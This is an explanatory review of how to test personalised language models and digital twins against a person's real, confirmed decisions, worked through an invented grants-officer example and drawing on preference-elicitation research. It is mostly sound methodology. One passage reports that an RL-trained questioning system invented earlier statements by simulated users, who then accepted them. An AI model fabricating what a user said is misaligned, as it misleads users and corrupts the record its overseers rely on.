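# Validating personalised language models against a user's own verified judgements

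## What a personalised model can be tested for

A personalised language model is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adapted to one person. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines it by its inputs, which are the question and data about a particular user, so two users can ask the same question and get different answers. The data may be a profile, old conversations, documents the user wrote, or the user's ratings and choices. Researchers call the model a digital twin when it is meant to answer in the person's place. No set of inputs captures a whole person, so every twin is an incomplete copy, as *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) points out.

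*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools customised for a person from agents that replicate the person. A customised tool succeeds if the user is satisfied with the result. Replication is harder, because a replica can satisfy the person it replicates and still give answers that person would never have given. The only way to find out is to compare its answers with the person's real decisions.

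In an invented example, a grants officer at a small foundation has decided 200 applications and refused about 70% of them. The officer says four criteria matter: the applicant's track record, the need, the cost and the benefit to the local area. The foundation wants a model that judges applications as this officer would. It builds the model from 140 of the decisions and keeps the other 60 to test it.

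### Three ways of personalising a model

The simplest method is to describe the person in the prompt, the text that the model receives together with the question. For the officer, this profile might contain the four criteria and a summary of past decisions. Nothing inside the model changes, so a profile is easy to write and correct. Its weakness is that a summary leaves information out. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey, and found that each of the three models they tried became more accurate when they replaced a narrative summary with the person's past answers in full. If a profile contains only demographic facts, the model may also fall back on a stereotype of the group, a risk described in the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

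With retrieval, the records stay in a store outside the model, and a search program adds those that look most relevant to each question to the prompt. For a community kitchen application, it would add the officer's earlier decisions about kitchens. Retrieval therefore depends on the search finding useful precedents, and some search methods match little more than keywords. The officer may have refused the earlier kitchen because of the applicant's messy accounts, in which case a decision about a football club might be a more useful precedent for the new kitchen. Retrieval also helps little when the store is small, and 140 decisions may include no close precedent.

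Further training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers usually train a small add-on, called an adapter, rather than retrain the whole model for one user. They either share one adapter among all users or give each user their own. Training can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write in a profile. It also needs a lot of data, costs more than the other methods, and can overfit, meaning that the model learns coincidences in the records as if they were the person's habits. Testers also cannot directly read what an adapter has learned, as they can a profile or a list of retrieved records.

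### Why a good imitation proves little about decisions

All of these methods can produce text that sounds like the person, and people who do not know the person are easily convinced. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages and mixed the imitations' replies with the volunteer's own. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. The strangers, who had only a basic profile, ranked one of the imitations above the real replies, while the friends ranked the real replies first most often. Training helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity count, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions and preferences. The study used one volunteer and a fairly small model, and even the friends were judging only how plausible a reply sounded.

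Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, came closer to testing judgement. They built twins of 710 people from recorded video calls between strangers, let pairs of twins hold a first conversation, and then asked each twin how much it liked its partner. The real people had met in a call that the researchers kept out of the twins' data, and had answered the same question. Making the twins talk more like their owners did not help in the test the researchers had specified in advance, and it lowered accuracy in a later exploratory round. I would not read much into the drop, because the speech training also damaged the conversations, with trained twins repeating whole sentences in about 70% of calls. The result for twins without this training is more telling. Their conversations contained information about how well the two people would get on, but the twins' ratings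 identified which of the two liked the other more in only 53 to 54% of pairs, a rate that chance could explain.

The gap exists because every sentence a person writes shows their style, so even a modest archive contains thousands of examples of it, while a funding decision appears only once per application and the grounds for it may not appear at all. A model could learn to write refusals in the officer's dry, courteous manner and still send one to an applicant the officer would have funded.

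Language models still have trouble with style as well as judgement. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that they struggle to reproduce the style of everyday authors, especially in informal writing. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores what a person says (opinions, memories, reasoning) separately from how they say it (words, tone, sentence structure). The models it tested did best on word choice and consistency of opinion, and worst on tone and memory. Because they had strengths and weaknesses in both content and style, a tester has to measure a model's decisions directly.

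### Verified judgements and stated priorities

A verified judgement is a decision the person made on known information and later confirmed as their own, without having seen the model's answer. The tester needs to know what information the person had in order to give the model the same information. Otherwise, a disagreement may reflect that difference. Confirmation removes slips, clerical errors and decisions that a colleague or the board made. Hiding the model's answer prevents it from influencing the person.

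Verified judgements are evidence of what the person decides in cases of a certain kind, but much weaker evidence of why. If the officer refused an expensive project from an applicant with a poor track record, the cost or the track record alone could have been enough for the refusal.

Stated priorities are what a person says matters to them in a kind of decision, and how much. They are evidence of how the person understands their own decisions and of the standard they are willing to defend. Whether these priorities govern the decisions is a separate question that depends on attribute weight, which is how much a feature of the options affects the decision, either as the person reports it or as estimated from their choices. For example, the officer may put local benefit first while the 200 decisions mostly follow cost.

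Economists call this the difference between stated and revealed preferences. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people could convey their preferences to an AI agent in words or through their past choices.

For about three-quarters of the people studied, their choices worked at least as well as their stated priorities, and many people misjudged which would serve them better. Choices still cannot replace stated priorities, because a person may regard a pattern in their own choices as a fault.

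### What a test could establish

The weakest claim for a personalised model is that it repeats answers already in its records. The foundation could check this by asking the model about the 140 applications it was built from. The check is worth running even though a lookup table would pass it, because a model that gets the officer's recorded decisions wrong needs repair before any further test.

A stronger claim is that the model predicts the person's answers in new cases. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the step from repeating known preferences to predicting new ones, using 100 synthetic users. Each user had ten preferences that appeared in earlier conversations and three more that a reader could infer from them. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. The models had additional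 difficulty carrying preferences over to new situations. But a language model generated the users and their preferences, so the inferences counted as correct were only reasonable ones. A real person may buy ethical cosmetics and ordinary bleach, so predictions about that person can only be verified against their own decisions.

Correct predictions do not show that the model weighs considerations as the person does. Suppose applicants with long track records in the officer's files also tend to run low-cost, local projects. A model that uses only track record will then match many of the officer's decisions. It will make a wrong prediction when a new organisation proposes an excellent local project, but the 60 test cases may contain few such applications. Whether the model weighs considerations as the person does therefore matters most when future cases differ from past ones.

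The most demanding claim about the person's actual decisions is that the model reaches its answers by the same process as the person. For example, the officer might read the budget first and stop if the sum is too high, while the model reads the whole application and treats an excessive budget as decisive. Their answers would agree, and cost would have the same influence on them, so agreement on answers cannot establish that the processes match, however many cases the tester adds.

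Each of these claims requires more evidence than the one before, but a later claim does not strictly imply the earlier ones. For example, a model that applies the officer's criteria faithfully may predict new decisions well but fail to reproduce one eccentric decision in its own records.

Another claim is that the model decides as the person would on reflection, which may differ from what the person did. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) borrows two terms from the theory of political representation. A delegate imitates a person's past choices, while a trustee acts on an estimate of the person's real interests. The paper connects the trustee with Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "extrapolated volition", the values people would hold if they were better informed, more rational and had more time to think. The review of human-centred models gives the everyday example of a student who keeps asking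 for direct answers although hints would teach more. Suppose the grants officer's records show harsher decisions on badly formatted applications, and the officer would be embarrassed to learn this. A model that drops the habit may be closer to the officer's considered view, but it will score lower on the 60 test cases than a model that copies it.

### Which use needs which claim

Accurate recall is usually enough for drafting. The model needs to recall the officer's criteria, earlier decisions and usual phrases, and the officer corrects the draft before it goes out. Good predictions would save some editing, but the officer still makes the decision as long as they actually read the file.

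A model that acts as the person's delegate, deciding on their behalf, has to predict their answers in new cases. If the foundation opens a programme in an unfamiliar field, the model also needs the weights the officer gives to different considerations, because the old decisions no longer resemble the new ones. Many people would not hand over the whole decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked adults about 45 scenarios from everyday life and work, and their comments favoured letting AI do much of a task while people kept oversight, approval or the final say. Human approval makes prediction errors less harmful, provided that the person would notice them.

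A model that stands in for a survey respondent must also predict that person's answers, but how accurate it must be depends on the question. A market researcher who wants to know what share of customers would buy a product can tolerate errors about individuals if they cancel out, but not if they run in the same direction. A researcher who wants to know which customers would buy needs each model to be right about its own person. Standing in for respondents is the intended use of the models in Stanford's simulations of 1,052 people and in Columbia's large study of digital twins, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025).

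Speaking for a patient who has lost consciousness requires more of a model. The patient may face a choice unlike any in their records, so the model cannot rely much on similar cases and must weigh considerations as the patient would. Relatives may also want to know what the patient would choose after careful thought, which makes the claim about reflection relevant. The patient cannot correct the model's answer. None of these uses strictly requires the model to reach its answers by the same process as the person, but evidence that it does would give some reason to trust it in situations unlike any test case.

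### Reading a test result

A held-out case is one whose answer the tester keeps from the model and uses only for testing. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset described in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), provides 500 questions per person for building a twin and 88 others for testing it. If the person who writes the officer's profile has read all 200 decisions, information about the 60 held-out cases can still reach the model through the profile.

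A baseline is the score of a predictor that has no information specific to the person. If the officer refused 70% of the 60 held-out applications, a rule that refuses everything matches 42 of the decisions. Other baselines come from the same language model without the officer's records and from a model given only a demographic profile. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) shows why the comparison is necessary. It compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with those of real people, and many of the models had low average error because they stayed close to how people in general, or the model by default, would answer.

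Retest agreement is the share of cases in which a person gives the same answer when asked again later. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe earlier twin studies that repeated their questions after two weeks. The officer might reverse several borderline refusals if shown the same files again, and a model cannot reliably match answers that change in this way.

The ceiling is the highest agreement any model could be expected to reach, given that variation. It can be somewhat higher than retest agreement. When the officer decides the same case twice, chance can affect both answers. If a model always gave the officer's usual answer, chance would affect only the officer's recorded decisions, so the model could match them more often than the officer's own second attempt does.

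## Collecting and confirming the person's decisions

Testing the grants officer's model requires cases that record what the officer knew and decided, and whether the decision was really the officer's own. Offices keep files for other purposes, so someone usually has to assemble these records.

### Choosing the decisions and recovering the information

The tester begins by choosing one kind of decision, preferably the kind the model will later make or advise on. Deciding whether to fund a first grant application, for example, is narrow enough for the same considerations to apply throughout. Renewals belong in a separate test because they also depend on whether the last grant did any good. Psychologists have found that attitudes predict behaviour best when both are equally specific, a result that *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) cites in discussing the limits of personalising a model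 from survey answers.

The tester also has to decide which answers are possible. Xu and colleagues turned survey scales into two-way choices by splitting each scale at its midpoint, which makes scoring simple but treats mild and strong agreement as the same answer. The foundation has a similar problem with applications that the officer funded at half the amount requested. It can count them as funded or make them a third answer, but it should choose before seeing any of the model's answers.

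Next, the tester collects each decision and the information the officer had when making it. For a grant, this includes the application as submitted, the version of the budget that the officer read, and any notes from calls to referees. It also includes how much money was left in the fund, because the officer may have refused an application in December only because the fund was empty. The tester must leave out anything that arrived after the decision, including the project's final report. If the officer relied on a phone call that nobody wrote down, the case is a poor test because the model cannot be given the same information.

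### Confirming the decisions

The officer should confirm the recorded decisions after a delay, before seeing any of the model's answers. The delay can help the officer reconsider each file instead of recalling the first decision. The two weeks common in twin studies are a reasonable starting point, although an officer may remember an unusual application for much longer.

In one workable procedure, the officer first reads the file with the outcome hidden and decides the case again. The tester then reveals the recorded decision and asks whether it was the officer's own and whether the file contains everything that influenced it. Revealing the old decision at the start would save time, but could lead the officer to approve it out of habit.

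The officer may answer, "Yes, I refused them, but I would fund them now." That refusal is still a verified judgement, because the officer recognises it as their own. If the tester drops every case on which the officer has changed their mind, both the officer and the model will look more consistent than they are. The tester should drop a case only if the recorded decision was not the officer's own or if essential information is missing, and should otherwise keep both answers. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* similarly uses human answers from two survey waves for each of its 600 evaluation cases and scores the model against each wave separately.

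Confirming all 200 files would take the officer days, but only the 60 test cases strictly need it. If the officer checks those before the foundation builds the model, the foundation can still replace any that fail with others from the remaining 140.

### Decisions made with an AI's help

Some recorded decisions may already reflect a language model's output. If an officer read a chatbot's recommendation before refusing an application, a match between that refusal and the personalised model's prediction may show only that two language models gave the same answer.

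The survey system in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) is designed to produce questionnaires that mix a participant's own answers with a model's. A digital twin predicts the participant's answers, and when its confidence in one exceeds 75%, the system fills it in and shows it to the participant as the twin's answer. The participant answers the remaining questions by hand. Anyone who later validated a twin against these questionnaires as if every answer were the participant's own would be partly comparing it with a twin's predictions.

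Participants may also use AI help that the researchers did not intend. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, used a model to interview 46 adults and found that a language model had rewritten three participants' main answers. One of the three had dictated the answers, and another had submitted summaries. Excluding these three people did not change the study's conclusions, but a personalised model is based on one person, who cannot be excluded.

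The foundation should therefore ask whether the officer used AI for each decision, and at what point. If the officer saw an AI recommendation before deciding, the case can't be used as independent evidence. The same is true if the officer read an AI summary instead of the application, because the summary then determined which facts the officer saw. If a model drafted the refusal letter after the decision, the decision is still usable, but the reasons in the letter may be the model's. The tester can score the cases marked as AI-assisted separately. A much higher score on them than on the others would suggest that the officer had been following AI advice.

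### Real decisions and invented cases

The officer's log is a valuable source of test cases because it contains the decisions the model is supposed to predict, made when money was at stake. But it limits the tester to the cases that happened to arise and whatever information about them survives.

With invented cases, the tester knows exactly what information the officer had, can include rare kinds of application, and can collect the answers in an afternoon. However, no money is at stake, and the officer never has to face a disappointed applicant.

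Economists have compared what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the purchase is real. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 such studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, so the typical hypothetical figure was about a third too high, and some ratios were far larger.

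In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave participants a choice between letting five mice receive an electric shock and pressing a button to shock one other mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know this. People who only imagined the choice refused to shock the single mouse about twice as often as people who faced the choice. Participants' answers to traditional written dilemmas did not predict what they did in the laboratory. Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied that Bostyn and colleagues had overlooked relevant evidence and misunderstood what such dilemmas do best, which Plunkett and Greene said was to reveal how people think about moral conflicts.

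For a test of one person, the failure to predict behaviour is more worrying than the difference in averages. If the officer is simply more generous on paper, the tester can estimate the difference from some real decisions and correct for it, but that won't help if the paper answers are unrelated to what the officer does. However, a written dilemma about a runaway trolley is very different from a real cage of mice, while an invented grant application can look just like a real one. I therefore expect a smaller gap between the officer's paper answers and real decisions, though the foundation would have to check this against real decisions.

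### Letting a model ask the questions

A third source is an interview in which a language model chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues introduced this approach as generative active task elicitation in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). Earlier methods either let users describe their preferences freely in a prompt or had an algorithm pick examples from a fixed pool for them to label. The new approach combined the freedom of the first method with the interaction of the second by having a language model read the conversation so far and write the next question. The model either invented an example for the user to judge, asked a yes-or-no question or asked an open one.

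*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* compared methods in which a language model interviews the user with older ways of collecting preferences. The 388 participants were asked about which online articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. Each participant spent five minutes giving information by one method. GPT-4 received the transcript, and then it and the participant judged the same held-out cases. The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's answer. The interviewing methods beat a description written by the user in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed, but many of the differences were too uncertain to establish an advantage.

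Concrete cases can bring out judgements that a person's written rules omit. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted an address ending in .edu.

An interview might also change the views it is meant to record. Li and colleagues compared people who had answered the model's questions with people who had only written a description, and found that similar shares of both groups answered yes to each test question. This suggests that the interviews did not shift the group's views overall, but some individuals could have moved in opposite directions without changing the shares.

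Later systems choose their questions by calculation. The method of Xu and colleagues first uses other people's answers to estimate how opinions go together. It then asks the question likely to be most informative about the answers it has to predict, updates its estimate of the person and repeats the process. It stops when no remaining question is likely to add enough information. On the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, it stopped after about eight of 131 questions and kept 93.5% of the accuracy gain that a full set of answers provides. A standard adaptive test kept at most 42%, but the difference amounted to only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy. On another survey, the method had to ask a quarter of the questions to obtain 62.5% of the gain. The experiment replayed stored answers, so it could not show how live questioning affects people.

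Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* that a similar method produced responses with 80.8% alignment to simulated users' preferences, against 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). When the researchers made the simulated users more talkative, the trained system invented earlier statements by the users, who accepted them. A real officer might object, but a tester should still have the officer read the transcript before using it as evidence.

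In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), adapting the questions to earlier answers worked best on real data when only a few questions were allowed, but a fixed set could do better when more were allowed. If the first answers are misleading, an adaptive system chooses later questions to refine a wrong picture of the person. A fixed set covers a wider range because its questions do not depend on the early answers.

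The results are weaker still when the test is less closely related to the interview. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned homeowners to an interview with adaptive follow-up questions or one with fixed questions, then built a twin of each person to predict their responses to real advertisements and marketing claims that the interviews had not discussed. Both kinds of twin predicted better than twins built from demographic facts, but twins from the 139 adaptive interviews were no more accurate than those from the 154 fixed ones.

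Su and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from interviewing people. Their 46 participants each answered 25 invented dilemmas after an hour-long interview. A model given the full transcript predicted 40.0% of the answers, a model given no information about the person predicted 39.2%, and choosing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. Among the 26 people who answered both kinds of follow-up question, accuracy was 40.2% with adaptive questions and 39.4% with fixed ones. The researchers used a second model to check the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. People had talked about their values and fears in general terms, which rarely settled a particular dilemma. The sample was small, but large enough to make an improvement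 of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

Xu and colleagues' method probably did better because it used survey answers to predict other answers to the same survey. The interviewing model should therefore ask the officer about funding decisions, including past ones, rather than about character. Su and colleagues recommend such questions but have yet to show that they work. Deng and colleagues offer some support, since their twins predicted ratings better when given the person's response to one similar task.

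Interviews remain useful for finding considerations that nobody has written down. At equal cost, the adaptive interviews of Deng and colleagues uncovered more customer needs than fixed interviews or professional interviewers did. But the cases an adaptive system selects make a poor test set, because it selects them for how much they will improve the model. The officer's answers to those cases can help build the model, while the test uses cases chosen without regard to the model.

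### Keeping the answers away from the model

The 60 held-out cases should differ from the other 140 in more than one way. The foundation could hold back the 20 most recent decisions, 20 earlier decisions on arts projects (leaving none for the model to learn from), and 20 drawn at random from the rest. The random cases test the model on familiar work, the recent ones test whether old decisions still predict new ones, and the arts projects test whether the model can handle an unfamiliar field. With 20 cases in each group, one decision changes that group's score by five percentage points, so only large differences between the groups mean much.

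Leakage occurs when information about the held-out answers reaches the model, often through near-duplicates. If an applicant was refused in March and sent almost the same application in June, a random split may put one in the records and the other in the test, and the model can copy the answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicate questions from their survey data, then randomly assigned 80% of the rest to building the twins and 20% to testing. The foundation should likewise keep all applications from one organisation on the same side of the split.

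Related questions can leak information about the test answers even when no question is repeated. Deng and colleagues raise this concern about Stanford's interview-based simulations of 1,052 people, because the interviews covered many of the same subjects as the tests, such as political views and family background. Simulations can still learn about a person from such interviews, but a high score is then weaker evidence of how they would do on new subjects.

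*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) suggests that the benefit of adding a person's preferences to their profile can depend on the subject of the questions. The researchers started with a profile of each person's background and way of deciding, then added a summary of the person's preferences and priorities, drawn partly from earlier answers about willingness to pay. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 3.4 percentage points on pricing questions but hardly changed on questions about cognitive biases. The researchers wrote the profiles from transcripts without the held-out answers and finalised them before the test, so the gain did not come from copied answers. The difference between pricing and cognitive-bias questions shows why the foundation should report the arts projects separately.

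Published questionnaires create another problem, because a language model's original training data may have included the questions and reports of typical answers. The unpersonalised model's score shows how well it can predict answers from such general knowledge, and in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study it was about 65%. However, if the training data included a public dataset with individual answers, a detailed profile might help the model match the person to their record and reproduce the rest of their answers, which a run without the profile would not reveal.

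The officer's files are private, but foundations often publish lists of the projects they fund, so the model may have seen some of the decisions in training. To avoid this, the tester can remove applicants' names or use decisions made after the model's training data ends. The tester must also search the model's own store of records and, for the test, remove anything that reveals a decision, such as an email that begins "Sorry we couldn't support the kitchen", a payment record, or an old chat in which the officer discussed the case with an assistant that remembers conversations.

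### Which decisions reach the log

A test set without leaks can still mislead if most of its cases are easy. Suppose 40 of the 60 test applications are so strong or so weak that almost any reader would decide them as the officer did. A model that gets these right and guesses on the other 20 will match about 50 of the 60 decisions, or 83%, without learning anything about the officer.

Kinzinger and Hartmann found this pattern when they grouped their questions by how well a model did without any information about the person. On the easiest third, accuracy stayed between 88% and 91% however much information the twins had. Moving from basic demographic facts to the full records raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on the easiest third and by 8.6 on the hardest, so nearly all the evidence of personalisation came from the harder questions.

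The tester should keep the easy cases, because the officer's real work includes them, and report results on the difficult ones separately. The officer can mark the close calls while confirming the decisions. Choosing the cases that the unpersonalised model got wrong would be unfair, since that model would score zero on them and almost any rival would look better.

A log may also lack one of the possible answers. Many organisations keep full files on the projects they support but little on those they turn away. If the foundation kept only its approved applications, the test could not detect a model that funds projects the officer would refuse, because approving everything would score 100%. Inventing weak applications to fill the gap would bring back the problem of hypothetical answers, and the tester might make them too obviously weak. Recovering real refusals from old emails and application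 forms is better, even if it yields fewer cases.

If an assistant rejects incomplete or ineligible applications before the officer sees them, the log contains no judgements by the officer on those applications. A good score on the log then supports using the model on applications that have passed the assistant's check, but gives little reason to let it sort all incoming applications.

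## Stated priorities and how well they match choices

A decision log contains the officer's verdicts, but someone has to ask the officer what should determine them. The officer's answer depends on how and when they are asked.

### Ways of asking

The quickest method is a rating. The officer marks each criterion from 1 to 9, but can give all four a 9. A ranking forces an order but doesn't show whether track record matters slightly more than need or much more. Dividing 100 points also shows the size of the difference, because every extra point for need has to come from another criterion. The officer gives 40 points to track record, 30 to need, 20 to cost and 10 to local benefit.

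Swing weighting derives weights from how much the officer values improvements. The tester describes an imaginary application that is as bad as possible on every criterion, with no track record, little need, the highest cost and no local benefit. The officer picks the criterion they would most like to raise from worst to best, gives that improvement a score of 100, and scores the other improvements against it. Each score is then divided by the total to give a weight. For example, scores of 100 for track record, 75 for need, 50 for cost and 25 for local benefit total 250, which gives weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the same as before.

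Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, infers how important each attribute is to a person from their choices instead of asking them. The person chooses repeatedly between options described by the same attributes, and a statistical program finds the weights that best reproduce those choices. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, needed only 14 choices per person because their program started from the average weights of all participants and adjusted each person's weights only as far as that person's choices required. A foundation with one officer has no group average to start from, so it needs many more choices to avoid very uncertain weights.

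The foundation could also fit weights to the officer's real decisions, but the program can't separate the effects of criteria that occur together in the files, as a good track record and low cost may. Pairs of invented applications avoid this problem because the tester can vary each criterion separately.

People sometimes reverse their preferences when the method of asking changes, so the tester should record which method produced a set of weights. These reversals violate what *The Construction of Preference* calls procedure invariance, the assumption in standard theories of rational choice that the method makes no difference to what a person prefers.

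### Importance depends on the range

A statement such as "cost matters twice as much as local benefit" means little until both people know how much cost and local benefit can vary. The standard conjoint formula, which Cash and Oppenheimer use, makes the dependence explicit. The program first estimates how much value the person places on each level of an attribute. The weight of attribute *j* is then

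weight of *j* = 100 × (value of its best level − value of its worst level) ÷ (the sum of these differences over all attributes).

Suppose that each extra £1,000 of cost makes an application half a point less attractive to the officer, and that going from no local benefit to a great deal adds 10 points. If applicants ask for between £10,000 and £50,000, cost can make a difference of up to 20 points. If these are the only two criteria, cost has a weight of 20 out of 30, or 67%. If the foundation caps its grants at £20,000, cost can make a difference of only 5 points and its weight falls to 33%, even though the officer still trades money against local benefit at the same rate.

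An officer asked only how important cost is has to imagine a range of costs, and the tester won't know which one. Swing weighting solves this by stating both ends of the range. A rating or a division of 100 points can do the same if the question states the ranges, which should match those in the applications the model will handle. A profile written for the model should also state the ranges, because "Cost: 20%" is of little use without information about whether £30,000 is a large request.

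### Can people report what influenced them?

Even a well-worded question assumes that people know what drives their decisions, which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson disputed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. In another, people watched a film while a power saw ran outside. They often said that the noise had lowered their ratings, although it had made no measurable difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about its causes, which an onlooker could supply just as well.

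K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that how far a report can be trusted depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can usually report thoughts they were attending to, especially if they speak during the task or immediately afterwards. If a researcher asks much later for general reasons, or asks about an influence they never noticed, they have to guess. The shoppers presumably never thought about position, so they had no memory of it to report.

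The two sides disagree mainly about how far the stockings result generalises. An officer who reads a budget and thinks "too expensive" can report that thought, but one who is harsher on badly formatted applications, or on the last file of the day, may have no such thought to report. Stated priorities are therefore more credible when they concern criteria the officer consciously considers, and an officer's failure to mention other influences is poor evidence that those influences are absent.

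In a typical study of judgement, people judged dozens of cases from a fixed set of cues. Researchers estimated the weight of each cue by regression, which finds the weighted sum that best fits the judgements, and compared the results with the weights people said they had used. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and reported that people overestimated the influence of minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty later found that many people who were poor at stating their weights could still pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's. Some of what looked like poor self-knowledge may therefore have been difficulty in putting a feeling into numbers.

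The older comparisons also assumed that everyone decides by adding up weighted cues. If someone instead decides by a single cue or counts advantages, a regression may give the wrong standard for judging that person's self-report.

### One hundred choices with nine attributes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, removed that assumption. Their participants made 100 choices between two options, each described by a table of nine attributes. Some participants chose between homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Others chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that they would be asked about it later.

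Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to their choices. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and indicated how much they had used each: deciding by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that mattered, and noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. The shortcuts can be combined, giving six strategies, including the full weighted sum, which uses no shortcut. For each participant, the researchers calculated how well each strategy explained the 100 choices and which weights fitted best. Only about 40% of participants had used the full weighted sum.

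In two further studies, observers saw another participant's choices one by one, then answered the same questions about that person and could earn a bonus for accuracy. If people work out their own priorities only by watching what they choose, observers who see the same choices should do equally well.

The correlations in the table compare each person's reported and fitted weights across the nine attributes, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. The observers' correlations are the choosers' averages minus the reported differences.

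| Study | Who reported | Average correlation | Named the best-fitting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 choosers | 0.80 | 35% |
| 1B: homes, new pairs for each person | 251 choosers | 0.86 | 36% |
| 2: films | 235 choosers | 0.57 | 47% |
| 3A: homes from study 1A | 212 observers | about 0.63 | fewer than in 1A |
| 3B: films from study 2 | 209 observers | about 0.32 | fewer than in 2 |

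These results are much better than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for the homes, and the mean guess was 0.44. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

Part of this success was easy to achieve because about half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the averages fell slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. When the researchers compared only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. People therefore knew more than which attributes they had ignored, although their knowledge was far from precise for films.

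The choosers' advantage over the observers suggests that the choosers had some private knowledge of their own decisions. This knowledge could have come from introspection, from memories of earlier choices, or from knowing what sort of person they are. Morris and colleagues think memory and general self-knowledge are unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. For a tester, the source matters less than the fact that people can provide information that an outsider looking at the same choices would miss.

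People were much less reliable at naming their strategy. Between a third and a half of choosers named the one that best fitted their choices, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. So the officer may be right that track record and cost matter most, but wrong about whether a high cost rules an application out or only counts against it.

Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it, not even scores on questionnaires about how well people understand themselves. An officer's confidence in their self-knowledge is therefore a poor reason to skip comparing their stated priorities with their choices.

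Self-knowledge may have been easier for the participants choosing homes than it would be for the officer. They saw every attribute labelled in a table, while the officer has to find need and track record in pages of prose. They also reported on choices they had just made, whereas the officer's go back years. People may also be unaware of their social biases or unwilling to admit them, and such biases are more likely to affect a decision about an applicant than a choice of home. The figures for homes are best read as showing how well people can report their priorities under good conditions.

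### How far stated weights predict new choices

Cash and Oppenheimer tested whether stated weights can predict decisions, which is closer to what a personalised model needs. In their first study, 239 people chose between sets of three homes with six attributes, then stated the weights they had used by dividing 100% among the attributes and by rating each one from 1 to 9. One or two days later, they repeated the tasks with new sets of homes.

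The weights fitted to a session's choices reproduced about 93% of those choices, against 82 to 83% for the stated weights. Much of that lead came from scoring the fitted weights on the choices used to estimate them. On the other session's choices, the fitted weights predicted about 83% correctly and the stated weights about 81%, compared with a third for guessing. Asking people for their weights worked nearly as well as inferring them from 14 choices and took far less effort. More choices would probably have improved the fitted weights.

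Stated weights were also more stable than fitted ones. The correlation between participants' weights in the two sessions, averaged across attributes, was 0.76 for stated weights and 0.47 for fitted weights. Estimation error explains some of the instability in fitted weights, but a simulation suggested that much of it came from the participants. If they had followed their first-session preferences exactly in the second session, the correlation for fitted weights would have been about 0.75. So when stated and fitted weights disagree, the reason may be that participants chose inconsistently.

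In Cash and Oppenheimer's second study, which covered homes, jobs, colleges and dating, stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.48 to 0.51. These correlations are lower than those of Morris and colleagues, but they measure something different. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person's reports matched their own pattern across attributes, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether the people who claimed to weight it most heavily really did. Simulated people who chose exactly by their stated weights reached only 0.59 to 0.65 on this second measure, so the real participants were not far below what the method could detect. Results were similar whether people stated their weights as points or as ratings.

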